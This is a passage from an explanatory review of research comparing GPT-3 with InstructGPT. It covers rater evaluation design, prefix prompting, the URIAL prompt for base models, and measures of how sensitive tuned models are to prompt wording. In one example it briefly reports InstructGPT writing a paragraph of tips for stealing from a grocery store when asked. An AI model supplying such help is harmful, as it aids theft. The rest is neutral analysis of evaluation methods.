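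With no instruction, 175B GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same, averaging 0.735 and 0.737 bits on Winogender and 0.410 and 0.413 on CrowS-Pairs. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT's choices became more lopsided, at 0.696 bits on Winogender and 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, against GPT-3's 0.796 and 0.362. By this measure, InstructGPT was then more biased than GPT-3, but the measure counts any confident choice as bias, even one that goes against a stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern in the direction of the choices and thought the tuned models had simply become more certain.

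InstructGPT also followed instructions less well when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and it could struggle to write a summary with a set number of sentences. It sometimes hedged on simple questions or accepted a false premise. The paper reports these errors as observations from using the model and does not count them. On the raters' fault tag for constraints, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on average, but it may still have failed often on the harder combinations.

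### How the design could push the result

Raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the team "really" cared about. The team had not wanted to train the model to refuse requests, since the right level of caution depends on the application and the model might learn to refuse even harmless ones.

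A published sample shows how the change in rating standards between training and final evaluation could count against InstructGPT. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced four other questions, while InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of tips. InstructGPT's answer is better under the training standard, which put helpfulness first. The final standard put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a rater applying it should probably prefer GPT-3's list, even though the list is useless.

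On invented facts, however, the change should have helped InstructGPT against GPT-3, which made them up about twice as often, and hurt it against the SFT models, which made them up least. The 73% win rate over the SFT model therefore looks somewhat more impressive, but the change could have moved the 85% win rate over GPT-3 in either direction. The effect was probably small, because in many comparisons with GPT-3 only one of the models had attempted the task.

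The choice of prompts more clearly favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written the test prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, so they could ask for what they wanted in plain words. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, with no significant change in the results. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT over the FLAN and T0 models, because InstructGPT had been trained on similar requests.

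The team also used raters' scores to help choose which version of InstructGPT went into the comparison. It trained several versions with different learning rates, which set the size of each parameter update, and kept those with the highest scores on the 1-to-7 scale. Selecting versions by the same kind of score used in the final test tends to inflate the result a little, because some of the winner's lead may be luck.

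Each comparison had only one rater, so a misread prompt or a random wrong click would go uncorrected. Random errors like these pull a win rate towards 50%, which would make InstructGPT's lead look smaller than it was. Errors that the raters shared, such as a common liking for a certain style, would not average out.

These features leave little doubt about the direction of the main result. Neither the choice of training run nor the change of standard could explain a lead as large as 85 to 15. The exact figure is less certain, because it depends heavily on a set of prompts that suited one of the two models.

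### Early studies by other developers

Anthropic, a rival AI developer, reported a similar preference in April 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models and chose between two replies at each turn. They preferred the models trained with RLHF to a 52-billion-parameter model trained through context distillation to behave as if a helpful prompt were always present.

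This study avoided two weaknesses of OpenAI's study. The crowdworkers were judging replies to their own requests, so they knew what they had meant. The comparison model was also stronger than a base model with no prompt, because it had been trained with context distillation, which Bai and colleagues describe as much like simple prompting. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, so the preference did not depend on instructions as detailed as OpenAI's. But the developer was again testing its own models with raters it had recruited, and the same crowdworkers' choices had supplied the training data.

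Crowdworkers also preferred the responses of Anthropic's best model to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team warned that this might not hold for real-world tasks. On academic tests, RLHF improved the scores of the 13B and 52B models when the prompt had no worked examples but greatly lowered those of smaller models. OpenAI's 175B model had scored worse on several such tests after tuning, so how much tuning lowers scores seems to depend on the method as well as on model size.

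*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which is sometimes grouped with these two studies, compared Meta's tuned chat models with other developers' chat models. Raters judged Meta's models better than the open models and about level with some of the closed ones. Most of the other models were tuned as well, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether people prefer tuned models to base models. Touvron and colleagues warned that their safety ratings probably favoured Llama 2-Chat, because the raters applied Meta's own content standards. As a further check, they used GPT-4 as a judge, since it had not been subject to Meta's guidance.

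## What the InstructGPT study shows about careful prompting

Ouyang and colleagues based their remark that GPT-3 needs more careful prompting on trying out the models. They did not measure prompting effort, such as the time spent writing a prompt or the number of tries a user needed, or test how a model responded to the same request in different words.

The paper contains indirect evidence about careful prompting. The team gave GPT-3 a few-shot prefix, repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, published examples in French and code, and scored the models under several instructions.

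### An hour's search for a prefix

The prefix test comes closest to measuring what careful prompting can do. Two team members competed for an hour to write the best prefix, and the winner was chosen by the reward model's scores. With the winning prefix in front of every request, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons, down from 85% without it.

The 14-point drop is hard to interpret, because the same number of points means more near 100% than near 50%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses, correct for this. They are also the scale of the reward model's formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model: the difference between two scores is the log-odds of a win. On that scale, InstructGPT's lead was:

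| Opponent | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% | ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90 |

By this calculation, the prefix closed about half the gap. The calculation also implies that raters would have preferred prefixed GPT-3 to plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time, a comparison the team did not report.

"About half" is a rough figure, because the margins of error on the two win rates allow anything from about 35% to 62% if the errors are independent. The Bradley–Terry model may also fit poorly, since its estimate of InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN and T0 models was about nine points too high. Similarly, it implies that the SFT model and prefixed GPT-3 are about equal, since InstructGPT beat them 73% and 71% of the time, respectively. But prefixed GPT-3 came out behind when raters compared it directly with the SFT model.

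One reading of the result is that prompting recovers much of the benefit of tuning. A couple of hours' work on a prefix produced perhaps half the improvement that OpenAI got from tuning with about 40 contractors and tens of thousands of rankings. The prefix also had to serve every kind of request, from shopping lists to rap lyrics. A customer with one recurring task could write examples of that task and would probably get better results.

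The other reading is that an hour's search for a prompt does not close the whole gap, even for experts. Half of it remained even though the two contestants knew GPT-3 far better than most customers did and had a reward model, trained on the raters' own preferences, to select the winning prompt.

Both readings are fair. The result is best treated as a rough minimum for what a general-purpose prefix could do, since nobody knows what a week of searching would have found. It is weaker evidence about how much effort prompting takes, because a good prefix can be reused. Once an expert has found one, anybody can paste it in front of a request. A developer can also add it automatically, so that the user does no more work than with InstructGPT.

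### Prompts written for GPT-3

Customers wrote the second set of test prompts for GPT-3 itself, and these prompts look different from those in the main set. One of the paper's illustrative examples starts a numbered list of baby names with "Alfred" and "Theo" and leaves the third place empty. Another shows a sentence in nonstandard English and its standard version, then gives a second sentence for the model to convert.

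People who wrote prompts like these had already done the kind of work GPT-3 required, so this is the paper's closest test of careful prompting by ordinary customers. Raters still preferred InstructGPT, though its larger versions did slightly worse than on the other set of prompts. OpenAI described the preference as significant on both sets.

This answers the objection that raters preferred InstructGPT only because the prompts suited it. The result is also less surprising than it may seem, because InstructGPT's supervised training included examples of continuing patterns.

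The comparison leaves out prefixed GPT-3 because the team reasoned that these prompts were already designed to work well with GPT-3. That is sensible, but a general prefix might still have helped with the weaker prompts. Some of the illustrative prompts are not careful at all, such as "Name some rare gems". Because the set mixes such requests with well-prepared ones, the results show how GPT-3 did with the prompts customers sent, and probably understate how it would have done with the best prompts they could have written. The team also reported these results only in a chart of win rates against the SFT model, so there is no direct percentage to compare with the 85% and 71%.

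### The French and code examples

The remark about careful prompting refers to requests in other languages and questions about code. In the French example, GPT-3 did not write the story about the time-travelling frog. For code, the team showed the models a short function that calculates binomial coefficients and asked what the list C was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. InstructGPT explained the list in a paragraph, though the team notes that its answer "isn't quite correct".

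According to the caption, GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time. A user could therefore get an answer by rerunning the same prompt, in about two tries on average, which takes some effort and patience but no skill at prompting.

Another sample suggests that GPT-3 sometimes needed little prompting. The prompt asked for a description of a function that finds prime numbers, and ended with the word "Description:". GPT-3 correctly identified the method as a prime sieve and began working through the code, but then wrongly stated that the square root function returns a prime. InstructGPT described the function too, and also made a mistake. Ending the prompt with "Description:" may be why GPT-3 attempted this task and not the question about list C, but one sample of each is too few to tell.

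Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages. When they asked for the frog story with a prompt written in Swedish, it wrote the story in English, apart from calling the frog a "groda". Unlike the French prompt, which had ended with "en français" ("in French"), the Swedish prompt didn't specify a language, so InstructGPT may have needed some careful prompting too.

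The team chose all these prompts to illustrate particular behaviour and did not count how often it occurred. The paper also doesn't include a more careful French prompt that got GPT-3 to write the story. The examples show that plain requests could fail with GPT-3 and succeed with InstructGPT, but not how much extra care would have made them work with GPT-3.

### Scores under different instructions

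An appendix table gives each model's scores on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, under three prompts. One puts six example questions and answers before the real question. Another instructs the model to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. The last combines the examples with the instruction. These are the proportions of answers that automatic scoring judged true, and both true and informative, for the 175B models:

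| Prompt | GPT-3, true | GPT-3, true and informative | InstructGPT, true | InstructGPT, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.284 | 0.251 | 0.712 | 0.689 |
| Instruction | 0.570 | 0.226 | 0.815 | 0.494 |
| Both | 0.438 | 0.242 | 0.610 | 0.315 |

GPT-3's score for true and informative answers hardly changes across the three prompts, while InstructGPT's falls by more than half. The prompts differ in meaning, and a model told to say "I have no comment" when unsure should give fewer informative answers, so a lower score can be a sign that it is following the prompt. InstructGPT's wider spread therefore suggests that tuning made it more responsive to instructions, rather than more sensitive to wording.

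The spread is exaggerated even as evidence of responsiveness, because GPT-3's score stayed steady while its answers changed a lot. Under the instruction alone, its share of true answers doubled, and the whole increase came from answers that were true but uninformative. Such answers made up 34% of GPT-3's answers and 32% of InstructGPT's. Both models had become about equally non-committal, but InstructGPT had many more informative answers to lose.

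Caution also does not explain all of InstructGPT's fall under the combined prompt. Its share of false answers rose from 29% with the examples-only prompt to 39% with the combined one, and adding an instruction to be careful should not have that effect. Reinforcement learning does not always cause this problem, since the PPO model, trained without the pretraining text, gave true answers 94% of the time under the combined prompt.

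The toxicity scores are easier to interpret. InstructGPT's score changed about four times as much as GPT-3's when the instruction switched from respectful to offensive, and the other two tuned models help to show where that difference came from:

| 175B model | Respectful | Offensive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.285 | 0.052 |
| SFT | 0.199 | 0.256 | 0.057 |
| PPO | 0.205 | 0.427 | 0.222 |
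| InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) | 0.196 | 0.400 | 0.204 |

The model trained only on demonstrations responded to the change about as weakly as GPT-3 did. Only the models that had also gone through reinforcement learning responded more strongly. The team tried only one phrasing of each instruction, so the scores can't show whether a different request for politeness would have worked as well.

### Whether a good prefix can replace tuning

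Later researchers spent far more effort than OpenAI's two contestants on finding prompts for base models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) developed a prompt called URIAL, a general description of a helpful assistant followed by three example questions with answers. The prompt is about 670 words long and goes unchanged before every request.

They tested it on 1,000 requests, with GPT-4 scoring most answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and ChatGPT scoring safety. The base version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, averaged 2.90 with a simple template that marked where the answer should go. Ordinary examples raised this to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Meta's tuned chat model. With two stronger base models, URIAL beat the tuned versions:

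| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The difference between ordinary examples and URIAL's suggests that the GPT-3 contest could have missed a much better prefix. But Lin and colleagues wrote their example answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly response to the question, then a detailed list, then a summary. OpenAI's contestants couldn't do this, because they were working before ChatGPT existed. URIAL therefore gets a base model to imitate tuned models, and somebody had to tune a model first to show what people liked.

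Style may also have influenced the GPT-based judge. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with its verdicts 87.8% of the time, which is reassuring, but a friendly, well-organised answer can sway people too.

Lin and colleagues also looked at which tokens tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked which tokens the base model ranked as most likely at each point. Llama 2 7B and its chat version had the same top token 77.7% of the time, and the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The largest differences were in words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were concentrated near the start of an answer.

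This supports OpenAI's view that tuning mostly unlocks existing abilities, but the method makes the models look more alike than they are in use. At each point, the base model was given everything the tuned model had already written, and a half-finished good answer is an excellent prompt. Given only the question, the base model might have started with another question and never reached the words on which the two agreed.

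### Harder tests for prompted base models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench. This benchmark asks a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The tuned model had the higher average in all nine pairs. These are four of them:

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
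|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned versions on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which had been in the original study. It trailed the tuned versions of the other models, including GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI had let the researchers use. Whether a prompt can match tuning therefore depends partly on how good the tuning is. For example, the tuned version of Mistral's next release scored 8.06 on first answers, up from 7.31 for the previous one, while the new base model with URIAL scored 6.99.

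The follow-up scores were low partly because the prompt contained no examples of longer conversations. When Zhao and colleagues rewrote the examples with two turns each, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

They also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text, such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one, and a penalty on repeating words. With URIAL's settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. The base model's scores varied a great deal across the settings they tried, while the tuned model's stayed about the same.

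Prompting a base model well can therefore include choosing its settings carefully. OpenAI's team had run into the same problem when producing extra samples for the InstructGPT paper, and ran GPT-3 at a lower temperature than InstructGPT because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures.

Adding more good examples to the prompt helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. Choosing examples well worked better than adding more. With three more examples found by an automatic search, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on first answers in MT-Bench, close to its tuned version's 8.27. But the search picked the examples that most improved the MT-Bench score, so some of the gain may not carry over to other requests.

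Prompts of this kind could also be fragile. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the answers in that six-example prompt by one place, so that each followed the wrong question, the score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. When they gave the answers without any questions, it fell only to 6.98. The examples seem to work partly by showing what an answer should look like.

The most informative experiment compared putting between 3 and 4,000 examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. When the examples were high-quality, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. So for a single request, prompting can work about as well as light supervised tuning. Much of the remaining gap with commercial tuned models may come from their preference training and far larger amounts of training data.

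### Prompting in other languages and in small models

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested whether URIAL works outside English, which bears on the remark about GPT-3's French. They translated the prompt and the test requests into French and Spanish, used an existing Basque version of the requests, and had a version of GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5.

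The results depended on the model. With EuroLLM 9B, built for European languages, URIAL was almost level with the tuned version in English but 0.32 points behind in French. Using six examples instead of three reduced the French gap to 0.06. With Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL was 0.76 points behind in English and 0.70 in French, and six examples barely narrowed the gap. In Basque, a model adapted to the language scored 2.98 with a bare prompt, 3.99 with URIAL and 4.57 after tuning.

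Bare prompts in French also produced more outright failures. With the base version of EuroLLM 9B, 19% of responses either ran on until they hit the length limit or contained code nobody asked for. URIAL greatly reduced these failures.

Small models gained much less from prompting. The base version of Llama 3.2 1B averaged 1.99 with a bare prompt and 2.70 with URIAL, compared with 4.20 for the tuned version. Even with URIAL, 13% of its responses failed outright. A user of such a model could not expect a better prompt to make up for the missing tuning.

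*RIDE* (2025), which describes another way of choosing and restyling examples, reports a more favourable result for prompting. With its prompts, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1 outscored the tuned version on three datasets. URIAL had already done well on this pair of models, so the result adds little to the case that prompts can match stronger tuning.

All of these base models are also newer than GPT-3. Their training text may well include more conversations with AI assistants, which would make them easier to prompt into behaving like an assistant. A short prefix that works for Llama 3 might not have worked for GPT-3 in 2022.

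### How much information a prompt has to add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the idea of unlocking into something measurable. The hypothesis in their title holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. They asked how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score:

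$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $P$ is a program that can use the model, and it may contain a compressed prompt, set of training examples or small change to the parameters. The complexity $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score. If a model already does the task well when asked plainly, $C$ is close to zero.

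Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers tried many prompts, training sets and parameter changes and recorded the shortest that worked. For the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, the best score they reached on school mathematics problems was 67.6%, which took about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). The best score on a test of obeying explicit constraints took about 25 million bits. After the developers had trained the model further, programs longer than 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) made little further difference.

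The later training mostly made good performance easy to reach, which is close to what OpenAI meant by "unlocking". Most of the shortest programs were prompts, but prompts brought only modest gains. Reaching a base model's best scores generally took training examples or changes to its parameters. That fits the GPT-3 comparison, where a short prefix helped a good deal but still left a large gap.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the later training included the training data for both tests, which could partly explain why so little extra information was needed afterwards. Later training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, the best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the training did more than give access to what the researchers could already reach by other means. The number of bits reflects the length of the final program but not the work of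 finding it, so it doesn't measure a user's effort. A prefix that took an expert an hour to discover counts the same as one of equal length written in a minute.

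## Tests that reword the prompt before and after tuning

A prompt such as URIAL can help a base model a great deal, but most people type requests in their own words instead of starting from an expert's polished prompt. Two people who want the same thing will phrase it differently. Ouyang and colleagues tried only one phrasing of each instruction, so their results can't show how much the wording matters. The evidence on that comes from later tests, mostly of other models.

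### Three measures of wording sensitivity

The simplest measure is the gap between the best and the worst phrasing. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, call it the spread:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Here $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ are prompts with the same meaning, $D$ is a set of test questions and $m$ is a score, such as the percentage of correct answers. The spread measures how much an unlucky phrasing could lower the score. But it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and it tends to grow as researchers try more phrasings.

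Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, uses the standard deviation, which takes every phrasing into account:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k - \bar{M}\right)^2}$$

$M_k$ is the score under phrasing $k$, and $\bar{M}$ is the average over all $K$ phrasings.

The two measures can disagree about which model is more sensitive. Suppose two models answer the same test under six phrasings, with these percentages correct:

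| | Scores under six phrasings | Mean | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 79, 79, 79, 79, 79, 61 | 76 | 18 | 7.3 |
| Model B | 68, 68, 68, 84, 84, 84 | 76 | 16 | 8.8 |

Model A has the larger spread, and Model B has the larger standard deviation. Most users of Model A would never notice a problem, but one in six would get much worse results. Users of Model B would be equally likely to use a good phrasing or a mediocre one.

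Scores also hide some changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing gets the same score as one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, therefore built an index from the model's own probabilities, without checking whether the answers are right. For one request written in $N$ ways, the index is:

$$\psi = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} d_{ij}}{N(N-1)}, \qquad d_{ij} = \frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i) - \log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

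Here $y_j$ is the model's answer to phrasing $x_j$, and $L_j$ is the number of tokens in that answer. $d_{ij}$ compares the probability of that answer under another phrasing, $x_i$, with its probability under $x_j$. $\psi$ is the average of $d_{ij}$ over every pair of phrasings. If a ten-token answer is 20 times less likely under the other phrasing, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 3.0, and dividing by ten tokens gives a $d_{ij}$ of 0.30. The POSIX score for a whole test is the average of $\psi$ over all its requests.

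### Early tests of typos, formats and unfamiliar phrasings

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) was an early large test of this kind. It added typos and misspellings to the test inputs and checked whether models still gave the expected answer. It included several API models from the InstructGPT line. OpenAI had not trained one of these, text-davinci-002, with PPO, so the results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

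Sclar and colleagues tested changes in prompt formatting, which should matter even less than a typo. They wrote a grammar for generating formats that could put "Passage" in capitals, replace a colon with a dash, or number the options differently, while leaving the instruction and the worked examples the same. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, in Llama 2 13B's accuracy on two equivalent formats. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model, the researchers searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Falcon 7B also still had large spreads after its developers tuned it to follow instructions.

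Format could even change which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points under one format, another format had a 14% chance of reversing the order by at least as much. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting a range of scores across formats instead of a single number.

Changes in phrasing also made models perform worse. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students in language processing. They gave these to Flan and T0 models, trained on academic tasks, and to Alpaca models, trained on answers written by text-davinci-003. All did consistently worse with unfamiliar instructions than with ones they had seen in training.

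Some of the benefit of instruction tuning therefore depended on particular phrasings. The test compared familiar and unfamiliar wording in tuned models, so it doesn't show that tuning made them more sensitive to wording. InstructGPT may have handled unfamiliar wording better, since it was trained on customers' more varied requests.

### Four base models and their tuned versions

Chatterjee and colleagues made a more direct comparison, testing four base models alongside their tuned versions. They gave each model about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each one, they made 20 versions with a different layout, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling mistakes.

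These are the POSIX scores for the base model and then the tuned one, where a lower score means less sensitivity:

| Model | Multiple choice, layout | Multiple choice, paraphrase | Open-ended, layout | Open-ended, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.25 → 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.25 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
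| OLMo 7B | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

Tuned models were usually less sensitive to layout than their base versions. But they were more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests in all four pairs, and to paraphrases of multiple-choice questions in three. Spelling mistakes in open-ended requests also affected every tuned model more.

For Llama 2, the rise from 0.25 to 0.66 means that rephrasing an open-ended request typically changed the probability of each token in the answer by a factor of about 1.9 after tuning, compared with 1.3 before. Of the four columns, open-ended requests are the closest to what InstructGPT's customers sent. A model can become much easier to use and still, by this measure, depend more on exact wording.

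Few-shot examples made models less sensitive to changes in the prompt, particularly base models. With one worked example before each multiple-choice question, the layout score of the Mistral 7B base model fell from 1.22 to 0.20, while that of its tuned version fell only from 1.46 to 1.39. This complicates any claim that tuning was needed for stability, since such examples made base models useful and people seldom used the models without them.

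The tuned models had gone through several kinds of training, so Chatterjee and colleagues also tuned two of the base models on FLAN alone, without any human preferences. For paraphrases of open-ended requests, this hardly changed Llama 2's score, from 0.25 to 0.27. Meta's chat version scored 0.66, so the rest of the increase must come from something else in its training. RLHF is one candidate, but Meta's demonstrations also differed from FLAN, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

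The paper's discussion describes the chat versions as less sensitive than the FLAN-tuned models except for multiple-choice layouts. That is true for spelling mistakes, but for paraphrased open-ended requests, both FLAN-tuned models had lower sensitivity scores than the chat versions.

### Whether sharper probabilities raise the index

RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that it helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made repeated answers to the same prompt much more alike. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, also describes the models' output as low in entropy, with probability concentrated on the more likely answers.

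An index built from probabilities could rise simply because tuning sharpens them. Suppose a base model answers "yes" to one phrasing of a question with a probability of 60%, and to another with a probability of 40%. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.41. If tuning cubes the odds, the probabilities become 77% and 23%, and the logarithm triples to 1.22, although the model still favours "yes" for one phrasing and "no" for the other.

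Sharpening can also lower the index. If "yes" had a probability of 90% under one phrasing and 80% under the other, sharpening would reduce the logarithm from 0.12 to 0.01. So sharpening exaggerates the difference between phrasings that lead to different answers, but shrinks it when both strongly favor the same answer.

Multiple-choice questions often have one clear answer, but an open-ended request can have thousands of good ones. If a request to explain the moon landing is reworded, a tuned model might begin with "Long ago" instead of "In 1969". Each opening may be very likely after the wording that produced it and unlikely after the other, even if both explanations would teach a child the same things. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when answers differ in words but not in meaning. This could explain much of the rise for open-ended paraphrases.

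The rise would still be partly real. If the software picks answers at random according to their probabilities, sharpening lowers the chance that the yes-or-no model gives the same answer to both phrasings from 48% to 35%, but the user sees no change if the software always picks the most likely answer. Researchers could isolate the effect by sharpening the base model's probabilities until they were as concentrated as the tuned model's, then comparing the two scores again.

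The same team, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, later tested whether the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning contributes to the problem. That loss trains the model to predict the answer's tokens but not the prompt's. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gave prompt and answer tokens separate weights between 0 and 1. The team trained 525 models, one for each combination of 35 weight settings, five base models and three datasets.

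The usual loss gave the lowest POSIX score in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. This is little evidence against it, because any one of 35 equally good settings would be expected to score lowest in less than one of 15 pairings. Better evidence is that the usual loss often left models more sensitive than their base versions, including Llama 3 8B on all three datasets. Putting less weight on the answer tokens consistently reduced sensitivity.

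These models had learned only from example answers, so tuning does not need human preferences to raise the index. It may not need sharpening either. In most of the models the team examined, ordinary fine-tuning left the probabilities of the dataset's answers about the same and made the prompts themselves less likely. But POSIX uses the model's own answers, whose probabilities could have changed more.

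### Fine-tuning for a single task

Choi tested the same models before and after further training, using a web search task. Each model judged whether each of 100 passages was relevant to a query, and those judgments determined the passages' order. Choi scored the order with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are in the top ten. Choi trained each model on 10,000 labelled examples with one fixed instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases of that instruction it had not seen.

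These are the standard deviations across the ten paraphrases for three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from China:

| Model size | Before | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity to rewording fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. The smallest had the most room to improve, since its score before training ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. At 8B, neither training instruction changed sensitivity by a statistically reliable amount, though the difference between the two instructions was reliable. Average performance improved at every size, so better performance on a task did not guarantee less sensitivity to wording.

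Choi's experiment did not test RLHF. The models learned from correct labels, with no human preferences or reward model, on a single task with two permitted answers. They had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so Choi measured the effect of adapting an existing assistant to a narrow job, which may be quite different from the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. Even so, a model that sees one instruction thousands of times could easily have become dependent on it, and the two smaller models became less dependent on it.

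### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Many tests look for an exact string or compare the probabilities of the permitted options. If a prompt numbers the options 1 to 4 and the model replies with the text of the right option instead of its number, a rigid scorer may mark it wrong.

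They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each, and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

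This is a serious problem for tests such as Sclar and colleagues', which scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the permitted options. But it doesn't mean that wording has no effect. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, or 600 answers per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48%.

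Average accuracy can stay the same when rewording a prompt changes individual results, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Suppose one phrasing leads to correct answers on questions 1 to 40 of a 50-question test, and another on questions 11 to 50. Both score 80%, but their results differ on 20 questions. A researcher comparing models may care only about the average, but the choice of phrasing can still determine whether a user with one question gets a correct answer.

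Choi found another way that scoring can change the result. On a product-search task, the 8B model seemed to become more sensitive to rewording after training when it wrote out its label, with the standard deviation rising from 0.012 to 0.014 or 0.017. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, the standard deviation fell from 0.014 to 0.012 or stayed at 0.014. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time on average, so formatting errors could not explain the difference.

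### What happens with newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways. They made word-level changes, such as typos, split words and extra spaces, and put padding characters, such as quotation marks, around the prompt. They also added context, such as personas and emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.

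For each kind of change, the table gives the drop from the original score to the worst altered version, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks:

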